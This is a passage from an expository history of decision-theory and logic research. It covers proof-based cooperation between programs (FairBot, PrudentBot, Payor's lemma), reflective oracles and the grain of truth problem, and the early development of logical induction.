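4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

No chain of proofs can lead two FairBots to defect against each other, though mutual defection might seem as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects only if the whole search fails. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that any statement has no proof would amount to proving the theory's own consistency. Arithmetic cannot do this, so it cannot prove that a FairBot's search will fail.

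The programs can be written in different languages and even use theories that contradict each other. One FairBot might search for proofs in arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, while the other uses arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the proof uses only ordinary arithmetic, which both theories contain.

### FairBot's fault and PrudentBot

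FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot could gain by defecting at no risk. The paper argues against seeing this as decency, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, but didn't. Formally, the person is in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus. LaVictoire adds that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict one's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. If one cares about the other party's welfare, the payoffs change and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

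According to LaVictoire's post, a better program should be impossible to exploit, cooperate with itself and with FairBot, and defect against CooperateBot and similar programs. He had already designed Masquerade, which came close but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. By his account, the group found nothing better until Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff had written software that computes the outcome of a match between any two reasonably simple programs of this type.

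With that software's help they arrived at PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- **Cooperation test:** Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** Arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The table shows the outcome of each match. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the move of the program on the left comes first.

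| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

When PrudentBot plays against its own copy, it must first prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if arithmetic proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, and the stronger theory includes that assumption. Ordinary arithmetic can check the stronger theory's proof, so it proves that PrudentBot passes the DefectBot test. Löb's theorem then applies to the cooperation test as it does for FairBot. If the DefectBot test also used ordinary arithmetic, PrudentBot would defect against itself.

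When a reader asked whether PrudentBots of different strengths cooperate, LaVictoire first said yes, then corrected himself. They cooperate only if each program's DefectBot test uses a theory strong enough to prove the consistency of the theory behind the other's cooperation test. He suggested using plain arithmetic for the cooperation test and a much stronger theory for the DefectBot test.

### Restricting the players to modal agents

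No general procedure can predict what arbitrary programs will do. The group made progress by studying a narrower class, which they called modal agents. A modal agent bases its decision only on whether certain statements are provable, and those statements can only be about how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. FairBot is fully defined by FB(X) ↔ □X(FB), which means that FairBot cooperates with X if and only if it is provable that X cooperates with FairBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when they provably behave the same way.

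Treating players as formulas had a precedent in "Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents", a February 2012 LessWrong post by a contributor called Nisan. Restricting the formulas to statements about provability let the group use provability logic, an existing theory of how □ behaves. By one of its theorems, if every mention of a player's move in such definitions is inside a □, the definitions have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Two modal agents therefore always have a definite outcome, which depends only on their formulas.

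Computing the outcome requires no search through proofs. The method comes from Kripke semantics and uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P counts as true at a level if P holds at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so □P is true there for every P, even a contradiction. Starting from level 0, one works out each player's move at each level until the moves stop changing. Those final moves are the actual outcome.

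| Match | First player's move at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |

The levels also explain why PrudentBot needs the stronger theory. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where it counts everything as proved. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent excludes level 0, so FairBot passes the DefectBot test. CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from level 2 onwards.

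General theorems became much easier to prove, and the software checked the paper's results. One theorem concerns agents that consider only how an opponent treats them. If arithmetic proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot's search succeeds. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so arithmetic also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. A program that meets LaVictoire's requirements must therefore consider how its opponent treats some third program, as PrudentBot does.

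The group also hoped to define a best modal agent, but largely gave up. Any agent can be punished for a harmless choice. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Each agent also looks at only finitely many levels, so a sufficiently slow opponent can fool it. Bárász and colleagues listed as an open question whether "best" has a useful definition.

In matching pennies, by contrast, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that this game has no equilibrium among modal agents, because whatever mixture of them one player chooses, the other has a reply that wins almost every time.

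### Critch's theorem for limited searches

FairBot as defined above searches through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and Löb's theorem does not automatically apply to a limited search. Bárász and colleagues relied on versions of the theorem for bounded proofs that logicians already knew. Andrew Critch worked out such a version for this purpose and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

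Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots that search proofs of up to k symbols cooperate". Suppose a theory proves that, for every large enough k, if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P(k) is true. Critch's theorem is that the theory then proves P(k) for every large enough k, if f(k) grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k. The theorem works because large numbers are short to write. A limit of a billion symbols takes only ten digits, so a proof about the search can be short enough for the search to find. Slepnev's 2012 draft relied on the same fact. Two FairBots with large enough limits cooperate even if their limits differ.

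### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives a shorter proof of cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. By this lemma, if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

Critch explains the formula in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it can verify that it will. The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines, each provable in the theory.

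1. x → (□x → x). This is true for any x, because a conditional holds whenever its second half does.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, a proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the theory has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but proving the theorem requires a self-referential sentence. Critch estimates that proving cooperation through Löb's theorem from scratch takes about 18 lines. He credits Scott Garrabrant with inspiring the theorem about groups. The lemma originally assumed an equivalence, and Critch himself noticed that it needs the implication in only one direction.

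Payor explained in the comments that he started from the idea that an agent should consider what its opponent is thinking, but assume that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. This assumption keeps the players from reasoning about each other in a loop. He disliked the Löbian method as a model of choice because he wanted agents to see that mutual cooperation was possible and then choose it, rather than have it follow from a self-fulfilling proof.

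For two players, Payor's idea leads to a rule equivalent to FairBot's, and Slepnev's 2010 rule is also equivalent to it. *Is there only one FairBot?* offers a conjecture to explain this, that FairBot is the only modal agent that cooperates with itself, cannot be exploited and consults no third program. A commenter who had worked on the question with Anthropic's AI model Claude replied that this holds for the simplest formulas, in which no □ is inside another. A counterexample outside that class is an agent that cooperates when arithmetic proves that arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates. In terms of the levels described above, this agent cooperates with DefectBot at level 1 as well as level 0, so PrudentBot defects against it.

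Payor's lemma may matter most for agents that are uncertain. Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), points out that someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x unlikely, so the reasoning behind Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. He thought Payor's lemma more likely to carry over because it needs only two basic rules about □, but he could not yet derive a decision procedure from it for the probabilistic case. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) was an earlier attempt, but its author later stood by only some of the core intuitions. As of May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version as a possibility.

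In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gave a still simpler derivation of the cooperation result, using Kripke's method. A commenter on Critch's post had already proved the lemma this way. That proof starts by supposing that x fails at some level. By the lemma's assumption, □x → x must then fail at a lower level, so □x is true and x is false there. Because x is false at that level, the same argument gives a still lower level where x is false, which contradicts □x.

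### Who took which step

The dated posts let us attribute most of these steps to individuals. The main exception is the definition of modal agents. The paper has six authors and LaVictoire writes "we" in his post, but MIRI credits the framework to him.

| Date | Who | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, 1988 | McAfee, Howard | A program that cooperates with exact copies | Construction |
| 1987 | Binmore | Players as machines that exchange descriptions | Reframing |
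| 2004 | Tennenholtz | Program equilibrium | Definition |
| 2010 | Slepnev, from Yudkowsky's informal rule | Proofs about behaviour in place of comparisons of code | Reframing, construction |
| 2012 | Slepnev | Conditions for cooperation that survives rewriting | Criterion |
| 2013 | The April group | Modal agents | Definition |
| 2013 | LaVictoire and the group | Requirements for a better program, then PrudentBot | Criterion, construction |
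| 2013 | The April group | No workable definition of the best agent | Giving up an approach |
| 2019 | Critch | Löb's theorem for limited searches | Proof |
| 2023 | Payor, Critch | The lemma, then cooperation in groups | Proof, construction |

### The objection that real agents do not work this way

People, companies and today's AI systems don't give each other their complete source code and then search for proofs about it. Bárász and colleagues conceded most of this objection. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and claimed to have shown only that such cooperation is possible.

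Searching for proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2010 Slepnev guessed the required proof would be about 10,000 symbols long. A reader estimated that a home computer could check every proof of up to about 50 symbols, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. LaVictoire said he would not enter a proof-searching program in the LessWrong tournament then under way, because it would run out of time. In a more recent tournament, which Daniel Filan described in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), many entrants simply cooperated with any program whose code contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you".

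There are several ways to reduce the computation required. LaVictoire suggested that modal agents could recognise one another and compute the outcome level by level. One of his readers proposed that an agent find a proof about itself once and include it in its code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that agents need far less computation to reason about each other with proofs than with nested simulation.

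Simulation can also work if it includes some randomness. One program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. A reader of LaVictoire's post described a similar program, MimicBot. Oesterheld proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that such programs and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. This matters because independent designers might well choose different methods.

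The exchange of source code is harder to defend. LaVictoire compared the setup to physics problems without friction, which leave out complications that a later theory can add. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) argued that agents normally have some information about each other, and that shared source code is the limiting case. But a limiting case is a useful guide only if the result weakens gradually away from it. Demski's comparison suggests that Löbian cooperation does not weaken gradually, since a small difference in the strength of the players' theories can destroy it even when both players are confident that both theories are sound. A probabilistic version of Payor's lemma would answer this objection most directly, but nobody has yet established one.

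## Reflective oracles and programs that predict each other

FairBot and its relatives predict each other by searching for proofs, so they can act only on what can be proved in arithmetic. Game theory usually assumes much more capable players, who can work out what each action would lead to if they know their exact situation. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that this assumption fails even for players with unlimited computing power. Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match, and each can work out the other's move. If the first shows heads, the second will foresee this and show tails. But the first will foresee that too and show tails, which is a contradiction. Starting with tails leads to the same contradiction, so the programs can't both work out each other's move.

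Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can decide this for any ordinary program, meaning one that doesn't call an oracle. A program that calls the device can therefore predict any ordinary program, but the device can't answer questions about programs that call it. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but not questions about programs that call the stronger oracle.

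AIXI has the same difficulty. It predicts using Solomonoff induction, which needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that run forever (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*). Solomonoff induction therefore cannot include itself among its hypotheses, and AIXI cannot model a world that contains another AIXI.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

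A reflective oracle takes questions about programs that may call that same oracle. The programs can also flip coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and for programs that are certain to output 0 or 1 the oracle O follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.
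- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

A program can estimate M's probability to any precision by asking about one fraction after another, but it can never confirm an exact value. The probabilistic truth predicate had a similar margin of error. Repeated calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when the question is the same. Otherwise a player could learn its opponent's move by repeating the opponent's call.

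A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. Let q be its probability of outputting 1. If q were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always output 0 and q would be 0. If q were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always output 1 and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be one half. The oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability one half, which the third rule permits.

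### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof treats an oracle's accuracy about itself as a fixed point, as the proof for probabilistic truth did.

1. Describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The other gives a claimed probability that each program outputs 1. The set of all such pairs of lists is convex and compact.
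2. For each candidate, define a set of acceptable revisions. A revised answer must be 1 where the program's claimed probability is above p and 0 where it is below p, and may be anything between 0 and 1 where the two are equal. To revise a claimed probability, follow the program for one step. If it flips a fair coin, for example, its revised probability is the average of the claimed probabilities of the two programs it could become. If it calls the oracle, weight the two possibilities by the candidate's answer probabilities.
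3. These sets are never empty, are convex, and vary without sudden breaks, so Kakutani's theorem supplies a candidate that is one of its own acceptable revisions.
4. In this candidate, the claimed probability of every program that is certain to halt equals its true probability. One shows this by following the program for one step, then two, and so on. The answers are therefore correct, and the oracle is reflective.

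The program that does the opposite of what the oracle says shows why the oracle must sometimes answer at random. Suppose the program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, so the correct answer is 1 when x is below one half and 0 when x is above it. The map from x to the correct answer jumps at one half, as in the example of the forecaster and the mayor, so it has a fixed point only if the oracle may answer at random there.

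The same proof covers programs that may run forever. The oracle divides the probability of never halting between the outputs 0 and 1, in any proportion. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

### How Nash equilibria follow

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can choose between them with a single call to the oracle. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

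(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes whichever action the oracle returns. If action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle returns 0, and the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is optimal.

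In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the first player shows heads and y the probability that the second does. Counting heads as action 1, the formula gives y for the first player and 1 − x for the second. If y were above one half, the first player would always show heads. The second player's formula would then give 0, so it would always show tails, and y would be 0. If y were below one half, the same argument would make y equal to 1. So y is one half, and by similar reasoning so is x, with the oracle supplying the randomness. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

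Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium of any finite game, and that for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes them play it. They also prove a partial converse, that if a finite set of programs calls the oracle a limited number of times, and only about programs in the set, one can design a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. Classical game theory needs a list of the players before it can describe a game, but these agents model an opponent as part of the world, which the paper likens to modeling a rock or a cloud.

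When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and the theory doesn't explain why. Slepnev raised this point in 2014 and asked whether such agents would both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein said they would, and added that this was not meant as a recommendation. Each agent compares its actions while holding the other's move fixed, so unlike two FairBots, they cannot reach mutual cooperation.

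### The grain of truth problem

In the equilibria above, each player knows the others' programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about players who have to learn how the others play. If the players repeat a known game forever, best respond to their beliefs, and give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth.

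The condition is hard to meet because each player's best response also has to be among the strategies that the others consider possible. One small class that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who thinks all opponents use these strategies will cooperate until it expects a defection soon, then defect, and that strategy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it. A learner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts. Finding a large class that contains the players' best responses became known as the grain of truth problem, and Marcus Hutter included it in a 2009 list of open problems.

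In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. The oracle fills in the missing probability wherever a program fails to halt. A program with the oracle can compute a weighted mixture of all these environments, so the mixture is itself in the class. Such a program can also compute an optimal strategy for the mixture. An ordinary program may never finish choosing between two actions of equal value, because it may keep comparing the values to more and more decimal places. A program with the oracle can choose with one call. A learner can therefore consider environments that contain other learners as powerful as itself.

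They also constructed a reflective oracle that a program can approximate. The program lists all possible questions and builds a tree of partial answer tables. A table at level k covers the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2^k. Running the programs in those questions for k steps shows whether the table already breaks the rules. The search extends tables that pass and backtracks when all of a table's extensions fail. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives an endless path through the tree, so the search never runs out of tables. The tables converge to a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell at any point how close they are. It follows that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. If one could, a program could use it to compute, without randomness, this oracle's answer about the program itself and then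 do the opposite.

Players who also have to learn the rules of the game can still fail. Leike and colleagues describe two learners who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but it starts out believing that any other behaviour will probably end all its future reward, so it never experiments.

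Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. This makes players explore enough that, with probability approaching 1, their strategies become nearly the best responses to each other. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for games with several players.

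### The gap in the 2016 solution

The 2016 paper said that Kalai and Lehrer's own result followed immediately for players who know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that it did not. Two of the four authors, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, had also co-written the 2016 paper. The 2025 paper says that the earlier one neither stated Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly nor proved a solution, because it concentrated on unknown games. The earlier paper never explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the result needs, and it wrongly claimed that players must know the others to be Bayesian.

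The repair needed one strategy in the class that gives any sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class would give it. A player who expects opponents to follow this strategy can learn to predict any of them. A weighted average of all the strategies works if the weights add up to 1, but the weights that favour shorter programs, as in AIXI, add up to less. Rescaling them would spoil the calculation, because it means dividing by a quantity that a program can only approach from below. Wyeth and colleagues instead wrote a program that has access to its own source code and divides by the oracle's completed version of that program. The definition avoids circularity because the program only queries the oracle about itself and never runs itself.

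Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar's theorem applies only if, roughly, for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always makes moves the randomised one would make with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues' class lacks this property. One of its strategies queries the oracle in round t to find out what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite, so it eventually contradicts every deterministic strategy in the class.

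Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if payoffs shift by small random amounts, two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued shifts, and that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two values are exactly equal.

This answer assumes that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might fit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also apply the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The assumption is more plausible there because the agent only has to share the oracle with itself.

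### How the definition was found

Fallenstein (2014) first published the idea on 15 November 2014 in *Topological truth predicates*, a post on an online forum for agent foundations research. Fallenstein wanted a version of AIXI that could reason about worlds containing other copies of itself, and drew on Christiano's reflection principle for probabilities and the mixed strategies of game theory. Christiano's result already allowed tolerance at exact values and used Kakutani's theorem in its proof. Fallenstein's new idea was to handle self-reference by making behaviour random, as game theory does. Probabilities now described how often a device in the world gives a certain answer, rather than how strongly to believe a sentence.

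The 2014 version took sentences rather than programs. Given two that could not both be true, it returned 0 if the first was true, 1 if the second was, and could return anything if neither was. The sentences could refer to its own answers, but any true sentence had to remain true when those answers changed slightly. The setting also assumed an inaccessible cardinal.

Christiano commented that few readers could follow this and proposed a version with programs. He had discussed such a version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He only vaguely remembered it when he read Fallenstein's post, and then found it in his old emails.

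Fallenstein adopted the suggestion, but at first the oracle gave useful answers only about programs that were certain to halt. Christiano questioned whether this restriction was necessary. In *Multibit reflective oracles* (January 2015), Fallenstein dropped it and let the oracle fill in missing probabilities instead, crediting the change to the exchange with Christiano. The change greatly simplified the mixture of hypotheses that AIXI needs, since one could now pick a program at random and run it without first checking whether it would loop. MIRI announced the finished papers in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (April 2015).

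| Date | Who | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Kalai and Lehrer | The grain of truth condition | Criterion |
| 2013 | Christiano, after talking to Aaronson, with Taylor | An oracle for programs that call it, unpublished | Definition |
| 2014 | Fallenstein | A version of AIXI that can model its equals, as the goal | Problem choice |
| 2014 | Fallenstein | Self-reference treated as a game with mixed strategies | Reframing |
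| 2014 | Fallenstein | Existence by Kakutani's theorem | Proof |
| 2014 | Fallenstein, on Christiano's suggestion | Programs in place of sentences | Reframing |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, after Christiano's question | No requirement that programs halt | Giving up an approach, definition |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano | The link with Nash equilibria in both directions | Proof |
| 2016 | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | A large class of environments, an oracle that programs can approximate | Construction, proof |
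| 2025 | Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor | A strategy that covers all the others in its class | Construction, proof |

It is unclear whether the definition was found once or twice. The emails from 2013 are not public, and by late 2014 Taylor no longer remembered which formulation the two had discussed. Fallenstein was also talking to Christiano about self-reference in April 2013 and might have heard the idea then, although the post credits only Christiano's published principle. The record also doesn't explain why the idea went unpublished for a year and a half after Christiano and Taylor worked it out. They may not have seen its use until Fallenstein connected it with AIXI.

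Some follow-up work was quick once the definition was public. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions about programs with short enough running times, and its author reports finding the theorems in about two hours.

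## Logical induction, from 2013 to the paper of 2016

Logical uncertainty is the problem of how to reason with limited time to think, a limit that agents with a reflective oracle don't face. MIRI's main answer to it, logical induction, grew out of work that Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began in 2013. Garrabrant later wrote an account of each stage, with dates, in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. Readers can check much of what he remembers against papers and forum posts from those years.

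### The proposal of 2013

In June 2013 Garrabrant posted on LessWrong about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. An agent might give two statements different probabilities, then discover that they are logically equivalent and need to merge the numbers. He isn't sure how much of this he had in mind at the time. Sometime over the next year he came up with a way to give every sentence of a theory a probability. The method looks for a set of sentences of which exactly one must be true, checks whether their probabilities add up to 1, shifts them if they don't, and repeats this forever. He conjectured which distribution the process would settle on, but had no proof that it settled at all.

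That December he described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski had published his own method in 2012, and thought Garrabrant's proposal was either wrong or equivalent to that method. Garrabrant later concluded that Demski was right and had the better method. He considers the meeting lucky, since almost nobody else was working on the problem. In April 2014 they started the first MIRIx, a local group for work on MIRI's research problems. Until then Garrabrant had not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

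They gave up on the proposal when they realised that learning A → B could sharply lower the probability of B. This cannot happen in ordinary probability theory, because A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. Learning it rules out only cases in which B is false, so B's probability stays the same or rises.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano and presented the proposal, though they had already dropped it. The group also discussed giving probability one tenth to the claim that a very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant suggested a new project to the Los Angeles group, based on a criterion he called the Benford test.

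In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this pattern, which is called Benford's law. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the law to a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The sequence begins with 27, followed by 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. A reasoner who must answer quickly should treat it like any other power of 3 and assign a probability of log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, to the first digit being 1. A program passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to a first digit of 1 converge to log₁₀(2) as the numbers grow, while it runs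 for far less time than it would need to compute the digits.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised test prevents this by covering every "irreducible pattern". This is an infinite set of provable or disprovable sentences that a program can recognise quickly, and whose truth values no fast program can tell apart from tosses of a coin with some fixed bias p. If a fast program selects some of the sentences, the share of true ones among the first m it selects may differ from p only by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√m, about as it would for real coin tosses, with more leeway for longer programs. To pass, a program must converge to the right p on every irreducible pattern without being given p.

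Nobody has proved that the first digits in the example form such a pattern. When a commenter on the second post of the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* doubted this assumption, the reply was that anyone who rejected it could substitute another sequence they believed to be pseudorandom. The post used the Ackermann numbers, another fast-growing sequence, some of which are powers of 10 and so must begin with 1. A later post in the series replaced them with powers of 3 to remove these exceptions. Garrabrant's account describes the test in its original form, with Ackermann numbers.

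The Benford test also moved attention to sentences that each have a proof or a disproof the reasoner lacks the time to find. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the first version of the Benford paper, Garrabrant explains that researchers commonly changed the question by assuming a reasoner who already knows every theorem and assigning probabilities only to the sentences that the axioms leave undecided.

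### Six months of failure and an ugly algorithm

The group searched for about six months without finding anything that passed. One failed approach, borrowed from Solomonoff induction, picked programs at random, with shorter programs more likely. Garrabrant (2015) described this approach that June in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* because he found its failure surprising and instructive. It is one of the few failed constructions in the field with a public description.

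In March 2015 he found an algorithm that worked, though he calls it "really hacky and ugly". To predict a sentence, it looks for a class of similar sentences whose truth values it has had time to check. It tests each candidate probability by running a contest between short programs:

1. A challenger program picks out a class of sentences that includes the one in question.
2. The algorithm looks for a short program that picks out another such class, so that among the sentences in both classes the observed share of true ones is close to the candidate probability.
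3. It scores the candidate by the challenger that does it the most damage, and gives long programs less weight on both sides.
4. It returns the candidate with the best score.

For the Nth sentence, this takes up to about N⁴ simulations, each as long as the time limit allows. Garrabrant expected writing the paper to be a chore, so he asked Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to do it, and became a contractor instead. MIRI announced the paper at the end of September 2015.

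### Two algorithms that each met one goal

Garrabrant attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015. Around then he noticed that his algorithm's probability for a single sentence might never settle. The original test had not revealed this problem because it used one probability for one sentence each day and never returned to earlier sentences. He changed the framework slightly so that it covered both his algorithm and Demski's method. Another post in the series, on random logical extensions, explains the connection between the two.

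Demski's method achieves coherence in the limit. The probability of each sentence converges as the program runs, and the final probabilities are coherent in the sense used for the probabilistic truth result, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. But coherence in the limit constrains only the final values. A program could give "the first digit is 1" a probability of 0.9 for every number in the Benford sequence, correct each probability to 0 or 1 once it had computed the digit, and still be coherent in the limit. It would fail the Benford test, which depends only on the probabilities it gives before it can compute the answers.

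Garrabrant's algorithm had the opposite fault. It gave good probabilities in advance to sentences that look random, but nothing ensured that its beliefs would converge or be consistent with each other. The Benford paper states that it makes no attempt to satisfy the laws of probability in the limit. He now set out to find one algorithm that did both, hoping that requiring both would force him to use something less contrived.

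### Inductive coherence

At the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in July 2015, Garrabrant defined a subgoal that he thought would bring coherent methods closer to good behaviour before the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state it for a program that gives every sentence a probability on every day. It refers to lists of sentences that some program can produce quickly, reaching the nth sentence in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. There are three requirements:

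- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
- If there are three lists and, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then their probabilities on day n tend to a total of 1. The theory need not prove which one.

Pairing the nth sentence with day n is important because it requires the reasoner to learn a pattern at about the speed of the program that lists it, even if the proofs are so long that the reasoner won't find the nth one until day 2ⁿ. Suppose that a fast program lists theorems, and that two other lists repeat a contradiction forever. Exactly one sentence in each trio is true, so the sum of the three probabilities tends to 1. The probabilities of the contradictions tend to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem on day n must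 tend to 1. Since a list may also repeat a single sentence forever, inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit.

Garrabrant had a criterion but no algorithm that met it. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method does. The method builds a complete theory by running random programs, favouring short ones, and treating their output as claims about which sentences are true. It accepts claims that are consistent with those it has already accepted, and otherwise discards the program. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it.

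Inductive coherence concerns provable relations between sentences, such as equivalence and mutual exclusion. It sets no requirement based on how often sentences of a certain kind are true, so it only partly closed the gap between the two goals.

### Forecasters that may abstain

In November 2015, at a seminar in Berkeley, Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test. It used sleeping experts, which are hypotheses that don't have to make a prediction on every question. A hypothesis about first digits can therefore make predictions only about first digits.

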